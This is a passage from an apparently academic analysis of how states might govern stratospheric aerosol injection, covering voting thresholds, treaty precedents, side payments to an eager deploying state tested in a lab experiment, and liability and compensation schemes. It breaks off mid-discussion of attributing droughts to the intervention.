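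Buchanan and Tullock also compare each rule with leaving the matter to private action. For SAI, private action means free driving. The free driver loses nothing by it, so no voting rule can leave a state better off if it already knows it would be the free driver. Buchanan and Tullock concede that members of a dominant group "would never rationally choose" on economic grounds to give everyone else an equal say. They add that their analysis has little relevance to a society where lasting coalitions are predictable and one of them already has the advantage.

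SAI comes uncomfortably close to that case. A legislature votes on many subjects, so its members can expect to win some votes and lose others. An SAI assembly would vote on the same quantity again and again, and a country that is hot today will still be hot in thirty years. But governments cannot be certain which side they will be on. India, for example, cannot be sure whether its fear of heat will outweigh its fear for the monsoon. On the figures above, a government needs only about a 30 per cent chance of not being the free driver to make joining worthwhile. This is a good reason to negotiate soon, before better regional forecasts reduce that uncertainty.

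### Why an outvoted state would obey

An early promise is worth little if the state can break it later. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask when states that nobody can compel will follow a majority decision. In their model, a proposal for joint action comes up in every period, and the action works only if all members take part. A member that dislikes the action can refuse, but the others then stop cooperating for good. It complies if

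gain from refusing once ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × average benefit of membership per period,

where δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the value the state puts on a benefit one period from now compared with the same benefit today.

In their two-member illustration, the action gives each member a benefit of 1, and costs a willing member 0.5 and a reluctant one 1.2. When the two disagree, acting leaves the willing member 0.5 better off and the reluctant one 0.2 worse off, so the pair gains overall. Suppose each member is independently as likely to be willing as reluctant, and they act whenever at least one is willing. Membership is then worth an average of 0.2 per period, the same amount a reluctant member saves by refusing to act. The reluctant member therefore complies if δ is at least 1/2.

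If members are less patient than the model requires, unanimity is the best rule they can sustain. A higher supermajority does not help, because a member that loses a vote gains as much by refusing to comply under a three-quarters rule as under a two-thirds rule. Maggi and Morelli also find that majority voting is easier to sustain in organizations that make decisions often and whose members usually agree. When some issues matter much more than others, members may do best to keep unanimity on those issues and use majority voting on the rest.

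The free driver has less reason to comply than the members in this model. Their preferences change at random from one period to the next, so a state that loses today expects to win later. The free driver, the bloc that wants 8, would lose 1.75 in every period, and patience would only make it give more weight to its future losses. It would obey only if membership brought something else it valued, such as access to markets, or if it were penalized for disobeying.

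Maggi and Morelli suggest that if some members are permanently more powerful, the best voting system that can hold without outside enforcement may give those members a veto. That would help with joint action, which needs everyone's participation. But the free driver can act alone, so a veto over joint action is of little use to it. It would want a veto over limits on its own flights, and a treaty that granted one would not restrain it.

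### Supermajority rules that already bind states

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, is the closest precedent in environmental law. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a decision called an adjustment. Article 2, in UNEP's current text, requires them to try for consensus first. If that fails, an adjustment passes with the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of those that are developing countries operating under Article 5 and a majority of the rest. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, and it binds even those that voted against it.

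States accepted this rule partly because its scope is narrow. A majority can use an adjustment to tighten a limit on a listed chemical, but not to add a new obligation. New obligations require amendments, which must be ratified, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Developing countries also received a grace period and, from 1990, money for the transition. A ban on trading the chemicals with non-parties made it expensive to stay outside.

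The treaty's founders had to change the voting rule to satisfy poorer countries. The original 1987 text, published by UNEP, required the support of two thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. This favoured the rich countries that used the most. A 1990 amendment, also published by UNEP, replaced the consumption requirement with the two separate majorities. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the protocol now has 198 parties.

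Under Article 19, as published on UNEP's site, a party can withdraw by giving a year's notice once it has been subject to the treaty's first limits for four years. An adjustment takes effect after six months, so even a state that gave notice as soon as it learned of the decision would normally be bound for about half a year. No great power has a veto, but the parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus and have never used a vote to bind an unwilling state.

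Few environmental treaties let a majority bind states that disagree. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, examined 491 amendment procedures from a set of 691 environmental agreements. Most of the procedures let each party veto a change, and those that allow a majority to adopt one often let the minority opt out. Under the Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, the parties had added 20 substances to the original twelve. China had accepted eleven of the additions, India eight and Australia none. Treaties between states of very unequal power tended to protect the veto more strongly. Bélanger and Morin take this as a sign that dominant states are reluctant to have their obligations changed without their consent.

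The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has a higher threshold. Its most important decisions, such as changing members' financial quotas, need 85 per cent of the total votes. Amending its founding treaty generally needs the same share, plus the support of three fifths of the members. Votes depend mainly on the quotas, which roughly follow the size of each member's economy. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, so it is the only member that can block these decisions alone.

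That power helps explain why the United States accepts the rule. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* recounts that the Western powers sought larger voting weights at the Fund's founding in 1944 to keep control of its decisions. Any member can leave at any time, with immediate effect, but the United States can also block any decision that needs 85 per cent of the votes. In 2010 the Fund's governors approved a reform that gave more votes to emerging economies, but it took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress had agreed.

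Only the European Union has regularly bound large states against their will. In the Council, where national ministers vote on laws, a qualified majority usually requires 55 per cent of member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A group blocking a law on population grounds must include at least four states, so the three largest cannot do so alone.

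Members accept being outvoted in the Council because they also get a common market, a shared budget and a court that holds the others to the rules. Even so, France boycotted Council meetings for seven months in 1965 and 1966, partly over the planned move to majority voting, which became routine only in the late 1980s. In 1993 the Council adopted a law on working hours by qualified majority, over Britain's opposition. Britain challenged the law in court, lost most of the case in 1996 and put the rules into effect in 1998. A member can leave the Union, normally after two years' notice, and Britain did so in 2020.

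The system works less well when governments consider an issue vital. In 2015 the Council voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, over the opposition of Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic. Hungary accepted none, and the EU's court took until 2020 to rule that it had broken the law. Member states still require unanimity for most decisions on foreign policy and defence, as Maggi and Morelli's model would predict. Governments would surely put a decision to change the world's temperature in the same category.

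The freedom to leave makes all these rules easier to accept. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organizations created between 1945 and 2014, and found exit clauses more often in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that need unanimity. They see these clauses as insurance for weak states against later decisions that harm them. In an SAI treaty, the same clause would also let the free driver leave. One year's notice would hardly delay it, because the state could give notice while it was building the aircraft, and Smith's 2024 advice is to take about two decades to reach the target level of cooling. A useful treaty would need either a much longer notice period or a limit on the fleet.

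### Who gets how many votes

One way to get the free driver to join is to give it more votes. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* (Macé and Treibich) shows that when membership is voluntary, the best rule gives extra weight to the groups with the least reason to cooperate. If nobody can enforce the decisions, some groups may need a veto. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics (AMSE, 2019) illustrates this argument with the United Nations, where the winners of the Second World War made the veto a condition of their joining.

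The five blocs show how much voting power this would take. Suppose the four less eager blocs keep one vote each while the free driver gets more. The result stays at 1 until the free driver has more than half of all votes, then rises to 2. It rises to 4 above two thirds and to 8 above three quarters. With these three steps, the free driver's loss falls from 1.75 to 1.5, then 1, then 0. If extra votes are the only inducement, the free driver joins willingly only when it has enough of them to dictate the level.

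Other weights would also change the result. With one vote per person, each of the five blocs has 20 per cent of the votes. If each state had one vote, and the bloc that wants 0 contained 60 of the world's 200 states, that bloc would have 30 per cent and could bring cooling down to 0. Weights based on the size of the economy would favour rich countries, many of which have cool climates. India has less than 3 per cent of the votes in the IMF, far below its share of the world's population. If the assembly copied both the IMF's weights and its 85 per cent threshold, a decrease would need only 15 per cent of the votes, so the United States alone could end any programme.

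A compromise would be to count both people and states, as the EU does. An increase would need three quarters of each. If a quarter of either were enough for a decrease, the result would be the lower of the two levels that counting people or states alone would produce. If a decrease needed a quarter of both, every level between those two would be stable, so a programme that started there would not change. The first version is therefore more cautious, but it would let a group of small states stop a programme that most of the world wants.

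None of these weights measures how strongly a state feels. Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, blame the faults of existing systems on the difficulty of reaching efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests. They argue that quadratic voting could, in theory, do both. Members would buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number bought, so ten votes would cost a hundred times as much as one. A state with a great deal at stake would buy more votes, but rich states could also afford more. Posner and Sykes accept that the idea may be too new and unusual for organizations to adopt soon.

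### How a quarter of the votes could cause rapid warming

The low threshold for decreases protects states that fear too much cooling, but it could also end a programme abruptly. Suppose 24 per cent of voters want no cooling and 76 per cent want 8 units, so the vote sets the level at 8. Then a monsoon fails, perhaps for reasons unrelated to SAI, and another 2 per cent of voters decide they want no cooling. The opponents now have 26 per cent, enough to cut the level to 0, and the remaining 74 per cent are too few to restore it.

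In Weitzman's model this is a very small improvement. The average loss per person falls by about 5 per cent, from 1.56 at a level of 8 to 1.48 at a level of 0. His formula includes only the level of cooling, so it leaves out any harm from the speed of the change.

That harm could be severe. If a termination shock brought back 1°C of warming over one or two decades, temperatures would rise by 0.5 to 1°C per decade. This would add to the ongoing warming, which has recently been about 0.25°C per decade. Farmers and ecosystems would have much less time to adapt.

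Voters who understood this might choose a slower reduction on their own. But a bloc with a quarter of the votes could threaten a sudden stop to win concessions on another issue. The threat would be more credible from a cold country, which has less to fear from rapid warming.

The simplest fix is to let a quarter of the votes start a reduction in cooling, while the treaty limits its speed. At a limit of a quarter of a degree per decade, removing 1°C of cooling would take 40 years. The assembly could also require a second vote after a few years before the reduction went beyond its first stage, so that one bad harvest could not end the programme. The treaty would have to set the majority needed to halt a reduction once it had begun. If halting it counted as an increase, it would need three quarters of the votes, and even 74 per cent could not stop the programme from slowly winding down.

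If SAI really was damaging a region's rainfall, reducing it over 40 years would be far too slow. The treaty could allow a faster reduction if a larger share of the votes, perhaps half, supported it, or let the assembly change where aircraft release the particles while the total comes down gradually. States that fear SAI would still lose part of their protection, since they could no longer stop a programme quickly with a quarter of the votes. They would have good reason to demand that the first deployment require more than three quarters of the votes, which would make the treaty even less attractive to the free driver.

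## Paying the most eager state to hold back

The free driver would lose by joining a voting body, so the other states could pay it to hold back. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when one party's activity harms another, the two can bargain their way to the outcome with the largest joint gain, as long as bargaining is easy and both know who is entitled to do what. Who pays depends on who has the right to decide. Nothing stops the free driver from cooling the planet, so the states harmed by too much cooling would have to pay it to hold back. Under a compensation scheme, the free driver would pay them instead. A side payment requires only two sides that both prefer the deal to no deal, not a world assembly, though it may look like rewarding a threat.

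Paying only the free driver would not be enough. In the five-bloc example, the blocs that want 4 and 2 would deploy in its place unless they were paid too. To keep cooling at 1, the blocs that want 0 and 1 would have to pay the other three at least 2.75 in all. They could easily afford this, since each gains 5.25 when cooling falls from 8 to 1.

*Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024) reviews a model with a similar result. A coalition sets cooling at the average of its members' ideals, and each state's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual cooling and its ideal. The states that want less cooling gain enough from cooperation to pay off those that would otherwise leave and deploy more. For the five blocs, the average is 3. The blocs that want 0, 1 and 2 gain 55, 45 and 35 when cooling falls from the free-driver level of 8 to 3, or 135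 in all. The blocs that want 4 and 8 could gain only 1 and 25 by leaving.

In theory, then, the payers have enough to offer. One laboratory experiment has examined whether people would actually agree on such payments.

### The experiment

Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, recruited 264 students at the University of Bologna and divided them into 132 teams of two. Each team stood for a country, although the instructions spoke only of "production" and never mentioned the climate. The two members of a team could chat briefly in each period and had to agree on every decision. A team chose how many units of cooling to produce, from 0 to 15, and earned

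150 − 4g − 10|G − G*|

tokens, where g is the team's own production, G is the total produced by everyone in its group, and G* is the team's ideal level, which was 2, 6 or 10. Each unit cost the team 4 tokens to produce, and each unit of distance from its ideal cost it 10. Too much and too little cooling were equally harmful, so Weitzman's λ would be 1/2. A team that was below its ideal gained 6 tokens by adding a unit, and nobody could remove cooling. The team with the highest ideal therefore had a reason to keep adding until the total reached its own ideal.

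The teams played in pairs for ten periods and then in groups of six for fifteen, with two teams at each ideal level. In the first five periods nobody could make payments. After that there were three versions of the game:

- 36 teams went on without payments.
- 36 teams could make free offers. Any team could offer any other between 1 and 150 tokens for producing less than, more than or exactly a stated amount.
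- 60 teams played with structured offers. The most eager teams could only receive offers, and the others chose from a short menu of 34 or 70 tokens in return for a total production of 2 or 6. In groups of six, the two eager teams shared the money equally, and received it only if both produced their half of the requested total.

Everyone saw the offers before deciding how much to produce. If the receiver did what the sender asked, the software transferred the tokens automatically.

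### What a deal was worth

In a pair with ideals of 2 and 10, the payoffs are as follows.

| | No deal | Deal, before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Level of cooling | 10 | 2 |
| Payoff of the team that wants 2 | 70 | 150 |
| Payoff of the team that wants 10 | 110 | 62 |
| Joint payoff | 180 | 212 |

The eager team loses 48 by holding back, and the other team gains 80. Neither team is therefore worse off if the other team pays the eager team between 48 and 80. A payment of 64 would leave each team 16 better off.

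The 32 extra tokens come entirely from lower production costs, since the two teams produce eight fewer units at 4 tokens each. Reducing the level from 10 to 2 saves one team 80 tokens of harm but causes the other team 80 tokens of harm. If production were free, as SAI nearly is compared with the harm at stake, the two teams would have nothing to gain from a deal.

The groups of six are a better model of SAI, because most of the teams want less cooling than the free-driver level. When the level falls from 10 to 6, the four teams that want 2 or 6 each gain 40 tokens. If the two eager teams share production equally, each loses 32 tokens. The joint payoff rises by 96 tokens, from 620 to 716, and only 16 of those tokens are savings on production.

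But deals are also harder to reach in groups of six. The two eager teams need at least 64 tokens between them to accept the reduction, and no other team gains more than 40 from it, so at least two teams have to share the payment.

### What the teams did

Without payments, the groups of six produced an average of 9.8 units, and payments helped only a little. The 9.8 average fits the overcooling that *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) had already reported from the same sessions.

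| Groups of six | No payments | Free offers | Structured offers | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of cooling | 9.8 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 6 |
| Average joint payoff | 586 | 605 | 633 | 716 |
| Periods with at least one payment | – | 68% | 28% | – |

The joint payoff was about 3 per cent higher with free offers than without payments, and about 8 per cent higher with structured ones. Groups without payments fell 130 tokens short of the optimum. Free offers closed about 15 per cent of that gap and structured offers about 36 per cent. Only the effects of structured offers were statistically significant, and even these come from a comparison of ten groups with six. The average with structured offers was 8.2, but the two most common results were 10 and 6, which were almost equally frequent, so groups tended either to reach the best level or to make no progress.

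The pairs did not do much better, although each needed only one payment. In theory, every pair should have made a deal in every period, but pairs made a payment in 29 per cent of periods with free offers and 48 per cent with structured offers. The average level was 8.3 without payments, 8.0 with free offers and 6.3 with structured offers, while the best levels for the three kinds of pair average 3.3.

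### Why so few deals worked

The teams did try to make deals. In the groups of six, they made at least one offer in 97 per cent of periods with free offers and 87 per cent of periods with structured ones. The problem was often that free offers would have benefited only the sender. Of the free offers that eager teams received in pairs, 88 per cent would have benefited the sender but only 28 per cent the receiver. Just 21 per cent would have benefited both, compared with 76 per cent of the structured offers.

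Part of this difference comes from the menu. Ghidoni and colleagues wrote it knowing all the payoffs, and made sure it included the efficient deals. For the pair with ideals of 2 and 10, two of the four combinations benefit both sides: 70 tokens for a level of 2, and 34 tokens for a level of 6. For each of the other two kinds of pair, only one combination does. A team that chose at random would therefore have made a mutually beneficial offer about a third of the time. The teams did far better, which suggests that they could recognize a good deal when they had only a few to compare.

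Eager teams also turned down offers that would have benefited both sides, accepting only 6 of the 14 such free offers and 62 of the 77 structured ones. Ghidoni and colleagues suggest that these teams may have come to feel entitled to their ideal level and so wanted more than the theory predicts, but did not design the experiment to test this. Confusion seems to have been a minor factor, since the median team made no mistakes in a quiz on the rules and few chat messages showed confusion. In one extra session, pairs with free offers had fifteen more periods to practice and still produced too much.

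In the groups of six, the payers also had to coordinate with one another. Paying one eager team achieved little if the other made up the difference, and either could reach 10 units alone because each could produce up to 15. With free offers, teams made two or more offers to the eager teams in 53 cases, and in 36 per cent of these, all the offers went to the same eager team. This helps explain why groups with free offers, which made payments in most periods, still cooled nearly as much as groups without payments.

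Structured offers avoided this problem because both eager teams had to cut production before either received any money. But the four potential payers still had to settle who would pay. If two of them pay 34 each, those two gain 6 each and the other two gain 40 each. Each of the four would therefore rather let the others pay, and if they all wait, the level stays at 10. In 59 per cent of periods, groups with structured offers made at least one offer but ended without a payment.

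The eager teams also had little to gain. Two payments of 34 give each of them 34 tokens for a reduction that costs 32, a profit of 2 tokens, worth one euro cent. Ghidoni and colleagues doubt that low stakes explain their results, because in pairs the teams that stood to gain most from a good offer were not more likely to make one. But that evidence covers only the senders of offers in pairs, so receivers in groups of six may still have seen no point in changing their plans for a cent.

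Either the short menu or the rules that made the teams act as blocs could explain why structured offers worked better. Ghidoni and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing pairs, where only the menu differed between free and structured offers, with groups of six, where the bloc rules applied too. The advantage of structured offers was not significantly larger in the groups of six, so they attribute most of it to the menu. With so few groups, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of the bloc rules.

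### Would states do better?

The overcooling does not seem to depend on the details of this experiment. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free‑Driving and Conflict*, ran a similar game without side payments. Their 192 students at the University of Wyoming decided individually, in groups of three that changed every period. The groups produced an average of 10.0 units when players had equal endowments and 9.2 when endowments were unequal, while the optimum was again 6.

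In theory, the free driver in the experiment, the player who wanted 10 units, should have produced everything. With equal endowments, that player produced only 6.4 units on average, and the players who wanted 2 and 6 produced the other 3.6. A treaty that paid only the most eager state could therefore fail to restrain much of the cooling, so it would be safer to make the payments depend on total cooling.

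States have an advantage over the students because they can talk to one another. The teams in Bologna could communicate only through their offers and their production. According to Ghidoni and colleagues, most experiments on Coase's idea let the parties talk freely, and the parties typically reach efficient deals. Experiments without free conversation had disappointing results, as the Bologna one did. Diplomats can spend years working out which offers the other side would accept, so the figure of 21 per cent is probably too pessimistic for states.

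Talking alone would not settle who pays. The experiment had only four potential payers, whereas well over a hundred states might benefit from a deal on SAI, and each could hope that the others would pay. A fixed scale of contributions, like the one the United Nations uses for its regular budget, would help, but states would first have to agree on the scale, and some might stay out.

The software also enforced every deal, which nobody could do for states. A payer might refuse to pay after the free driver had held back, or the free driver might take the money and then deploy. Paying in instalments would reduce both risks. Suppose the payers hand over an amount P at the end of each year in which the free driver has held back, and the lower level of cooling is worth B a year to them. If they refuse to pay, they save P once, but the free driver then goes back to its ideal level, and they lose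 B − P in every later year. They keep paying if

P ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (B − P), which simplifies to P ≤ δB,

where δ is again the value of a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. In the pair with ideals of 2 and 10, B is 80. A payment of 64 is therefore safe if δ is at least 0.8, and most governments are probably more patient than that.

Side payments can give the free driver a reason to comply as well as to join, since it receives the money only after a year without a large deployment, which other states could verify by satellite. This is an advantage over the three-quarters vote, which gives it no reason to comply.

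Yearly payments would still be politically fragile. A new government might refuse to send billions to a rival power, and the other payers would have to make up its share. The formula leaves out this risk because it treats the payers as a single party that never changes its mind. The free driver could also build its fleet while being paid to hold back, and then demand more because it could deploy sooner.

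### The reward for exaggerating

Everyone in the experiment knew everyone else's ideal level, but governments don't know each other's, and side payments give them a strong reason to mislead one another. Under the three-quarters vote, a state gains nothing by exaggerating. If other states pay for restraint, however, a state can charge more for holding back by appearing to want more cooling.

A team that wants a level of 6 might be paired with one that wants 2. Holding the level at 2 instead of 6 costs the first team 24 tokens and is worth 40 to the second, so if the first team is honest about what it wants, the payment would be between 24 and 40. If it instead convinces the second team that it wants 10, the second team would expect a level of 10 without a deal and would be willing to pay between 48 and 80. The first team would then receive at least twice what its restraint costs, and the second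 would be worse off than without a deal, because it would pay at least 48 for a reduction actually worth 40.

The payers can also mislead, by understating how much the cooling would harm them. A treaty might set the payment halfway between the cost the free driver declares and the benefit the payers declare. In the pair with ideals of 2 and 10, the honest figures are 48 and 80, so the payment would be 64. The free driver could raise it to 75 by declaring a cost of 70, and the payers could lower it to 53 by declaring a benefit of 58. If both sides do this, the declared cost is higher than the declared benefit, and they fail to make a deal worth 32 tokens.

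No formula can remove this problem completely. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an object is worth to them. For SAI, the object would be the free driver's promise to hold back. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, without an outside subsidy, no scheme can in general ensure that both sides take part willingly, report honestly and trade whenever a trade is worthwhile.

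A simple scheme shows why the subsidy is needed. The payers pay the cost that the free driver declares, and the free driver receives the benefit that the payers declare. Neither side can improve its own price by lying, because that price depends only on what the other side declares. If both sides declare honestly, the payers pay 48 and the free driver receives 80, so someone else has to provide the remaining 32. Since SAI would affect every country, it is hard to think of an outside state that could provide it.

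The theorem applies when nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. If everyone knew that restraint cost the free driver at most 50 and was worth at least 60 to the payers, a fixed payment of 55 would always leave both sides better off. States will probably seldom have this certainty about SAI, because the free driver may have more at stake than all the states that want less cooling.

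The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much it pays or receives. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently despite private information if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if gaining or losing money changes their preferences enough. Either condition may hold for a small state receiving a payment as large as its budget. They are less likely to hold for the United States or China, for which even tens of billions of dollars would be a small sum.

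An imperfect deal can still be useful when private information prevents a perfect one. If a treaty fixes the payment at 50 and the deal goes ahead only if both sides accept, neither side can change the price by misreporting. When the free driver's cost and the payers' benefit are independent and each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, this rule achieves three quarters of the gains possible with full information. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows more generally that private information destroys at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. A fixed price also resembles the short menu that worked better than free offers in Bologna.

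A further difficulty with SAI is that the value of a state's restraint depends on what that state would otherwise have done. Suppose a state that wants a level of 2 offers another state 50 tokens to hold back. The other state accepts whether it wants 6 or 10, since restraint costs it 24 or 48 tokens. Its restraint is worth 40 tokens to the payer in the first case and 80 in the second, so the payer expects to lose by offering 50 if the chance that the other state wants 6 is above 75 per cent. The payer would then do better to offer 30, because a state that wants 6 would accept and the payer would gain 10. But a state that wants 10 would refuse and go ahead, so the payer would fail to restrain the state that could harm it most.

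The payers could use heat deaths, crop losses and climate projections to estimate how much cooling a government wants, and base the payments on that estimate instead of the government's own claim. This would make it harder for a country with mild summers to pose as a free driver. But the amount of cooling a government wants also depends on how it weighs the risks of SAI against those of heat, which outsiders cannot measure.

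An eager state would therefore look for other ways to prove it was serious, and the most convincing would be to start building aircraft. Payments meant to prevent deployment could lead states to acquire the aircraft needed for it. Any state with the necessary aerospace industry might find even a half-built fleet useful in negotiations.

The payers could try to make a deal before any fleet exists. Heyen modelled two countries that decide whether to fund the technology before either can use it. As Heyen and Tavoni explain, the country that wants less cooling may be willing to pay to prevent the technology's development, because it expects the other to use too much of it. Such a deal could prevent a race to build aircraft, but it would make it easier for a state to exaggerate its eagerness, since announcing a research programme costs far less than building a fleet. It would also be harder to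 enforce, because small experiments are easy to hide.

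## Liability and compensation funds for harmed regions

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, would reverse the side payments by making the free driver pay the states it harms. Compensation would help the victims, and the prospect of paying it could also restrain the deployer, because a state that expects to pay for a failed monsoon has a reason to use fewer particles or none.

Under strict liability, a state pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, whereas under a fault or negligence rule it pays only if it fell short of a required standard. Horton, Parker and Keith (2015), in *Liability for Solar Geoengineering*, expect any liability regime for SAI to be strict. Most international liability regimes for dangerous activities are strict, and powerful states outside the programme would probably insist on the same rule because they would not have to prove carelessness.

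### What a deployer would choose if it had to pay

In the five-bloc example, the free driver gains 0.25 from each unit of cooling up to 8, while the bloc that wants no cooling loses 0.75 from each unit. If the free driver had to pay for all harm relative to no deployment, it would lose 0.5 on the first unit, so it would choose no cooling, which is below the optimum of 1 unit. The blocs that want 1, 2 and 4 would each gain 0.25 from the first unit, but the free driver has no reason to consider those gains because it earns nothing from them.

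If the scheme also credited the free driver for benefits to others, the free driver would owe 0.75 for the first unit, earn 0.75 in credits and gain 0.25 from the cooling itself, so it would go ahead. A second unit would harm two blocs by 0.75 each and help the other two by 0.25 each. The free driver would lose 0.75 by adding it, so it would stop at one unit. But somebody would have to fund the credits, and courts do not order people to pay for benefits they never asked for.

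*A Model of Solar Radiation Management Liability* (Pfrommer, 2018) shows that a negligence rule can reach the optimum without credits. A court would set a permitted level by weighing the harms and benefits to every state, and a deployer that exceeded it would pay for all the harm it caused. In the example, the permitted level is 1, and the free driver would stay there and pay nothing, so the bloc that wants no cooling would get no compensation. Pfrommer doubts that a court would apply such a rule, because international law generally does not let judges consider effects on states that are not part of the case.

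The result also depends on how the court defines harm. The bloc that wants 4 loses 1 with no cooling, and loses more than that only when cooling passes about 5.3. If harm means being worse off than without SAI, this bloc can claim nothing when cooling is between 4 and 5.3, although each increase within that range hurts it. Pfrommer's alternative is to measure harm from each victim's ideal level.

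Suppose the free driver has ten times as much at stake per unit as the others, which moves the optimum to 4. Under strict liability, it would choose 4 if the court measured harm relative to each bloc's ideal, and about 5.3 if the court measured harm relative to no deployment. Both outcomes are better than that of the three-quarters vote, which would stay at 1. Liability works better here because the free driver weighs its own need for cooling against the compensation it would owe, so nobody else has to know how great that need is. However, the court would still have to estimate the victims' losses, which every claimant has a reason to exaggerate.

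Strict liability leads to no cooling in the original example because losses there rise linearly with distance from the ideal. If losses rose with the square of that distance, a little cooling would do almost no harm to the bloc that wants none, and the free driver would choose about 1.6, close to the optimum of 1.9. Pfrommer used squared losses in his calculations for 22 regions, which draw on 13 climate models. He assumed that each region wants its preindustrial climate back, and analyzed temperature and rainfall separately. In his results, an SAI level of 1 would return the global average temperature to its preindustrial value, and damage is a percentage of what warming would cause without SAI.

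| | Level (temperature) | Damage (temperature) | Level (rainfall) | Damage (rainfall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.81 | 5.1% |
| Free driver, no liability | 1.12 | 1.8% | 2.93 | 658% |
| Strict liability, harm counted from each region's ideal | 0.96 | 0.3% | 0.74 | 5.8% |
| Strict liability, harm counted from no deployment | 1.12 | 1.8% | 1.03 | 12.1% |

The free driver would do little damage if only temperature mattered. But if only rainfall mattered, the region that needs the most particles to recover its old rainfall would make the world more than six times worse off than warming alone would. Either form of strict liability would prevent nearly all of that damage, but the model assumes that a court can measure every harm and that the deployer always pays.

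### One satellite and C$3 million

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is the only treaty that makes governments, rather than companies, the main parties liable for a lawful but dangerous activity. A state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. For collisions in space, the state pays only if it was at fault. Only governments can bring claims. If negotiations fail, a commission hears the case, with one member from each side and a third whom both sides accept. The convention does not cap compensation, but the commission's award is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound.

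The only claim that Horton and his co-authors found concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite that fell on northern Canada in 1978 and scattered about 100 kilograms of mostly radioactive debris. The debris posed no significant danger to people, but finding and analysing it cost Canada about C$14 million. The Soviet Union signalled that it would not pay for fixed costs such as administration, so in January 1979 Canada claimed only about C$6 million. After talks, the two countries settled for C$3 million in April 1981.

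Horton and colleagues take this as evidence that liability between states can work, even between Cold War opponents, though they warn against generalising from a single case. They also concede that Canada recovered less than a quarter of what it had spent. The claim was about as easy as a claim can be, because nobody doubted whose satellite it was and Canada had a record of its costs. The payment was worth about $6 million in 2015. For SAI, Horton and colleagues assume the worst-hit countries might lose about 1 per cent of national income, which would be $10 billion for a country the size of Indonesia and $100 billion for one the size of China. A government willing to pay $6 million to close an embarrassing case might well refuse to pay more than a thousand times as much.

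They expected governments to run any SAI programme, partly because private firms would be unable to get insurance. Investors have since put about $116 million into solar geoengineering companies, according to Politico's *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions*. This makes another feature of space law more relevant. A launching state includes any state from whose territory an object is launched, and a similar rule for SAI would make a government liable for damage caused by a company that flew from its airfields.

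### Oil spills and money collected in advance

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Britain and spilled 32 million gallons of crude oil, which fouled British and French coasts. A Bermudan company owned the ship, which was registered in Liberia. An American oil company had chartered it and sub-chartered it to British Petroleum. The resulting legal complications persuaded governments and industry to set up a system that made clear whom victims should claim from.

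A 1969 convention made a tanker's owner strictly liable for oil spills up to a fixed limit, required the owner to carry insurance, and let victims claim directly from the insurer. A second convention, in 1971, created a compensation fund, financed in advance by an annual levy on companies that import oil. The fund pays when the damage exceeds the owner's limit, the owner cannot pay, or nobody is liable. In 2003 governments added an optional fund, which raised the total available for one spill in the states that joined to 750 million special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account), or about $1.3 billion in 2014 dollars. By 2013 the funds had paid £569 million for 147 incidents, and the parties had settled the vast majority of claims out of court.

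Governments have repeatedly had to raise the limits because large spills cost more than the system could pay. Horton and colleagues see these revisions as a strength, since a regime for SAI would also face surprises. They would copy the practice of collecting money in advance, because it reassures potential victims and lets them claim from a neutral body without accusing another government. They suggest that the fossil fuel industry might finance such a fund. They also cite some evidence that liability made shipping companies more careful, and tanker spills have fallen sharply since the 1960s. But safety rules for tankers became stricter over the same period, so liability cannot explain the whole decline.

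The compulsory insurance used in shipping would not work for SAI, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in one another's courts. Shipowners also need access to foreign ports, where officials can check their insurance certificates, whereas the free driver's aircraft could take off and land at home.

A fund also gives the deployer less reason to hold back, because other contributors pay part of the compensation it would otherwise owe. In the five-bloc example, with harm measured from each bloc's ideal, the free driver would choose the following levels.

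| Free driver's share of the compensation | Level it chooses |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| One fifth | 1 |
| One tenth | 4 |
| None | 8 |

A share of one fifth gives the optimum here because the discount happens to offset the credits the free driver does not receive. Finding the right share in practice would require knowing every bloc's losses. If oil companies financed the whole fund, the victims would be compensated, but the free driver would cool as much as if there were no liability.

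### Proving that SAI caused a drought

Courts traditionally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. For a single drought under SAI, nobody could answer that with certainty, because droughts also happen without it. Climate scientists can instead estimate how much SAI changed the odds. They run many simulations of the climate with and without SAI, and count how often a drought of that severity occurs in each. If the yearly probability is P₁ with SAI and P₀ without it, the fraction of attributable risk is

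1 − P₀/P₁.

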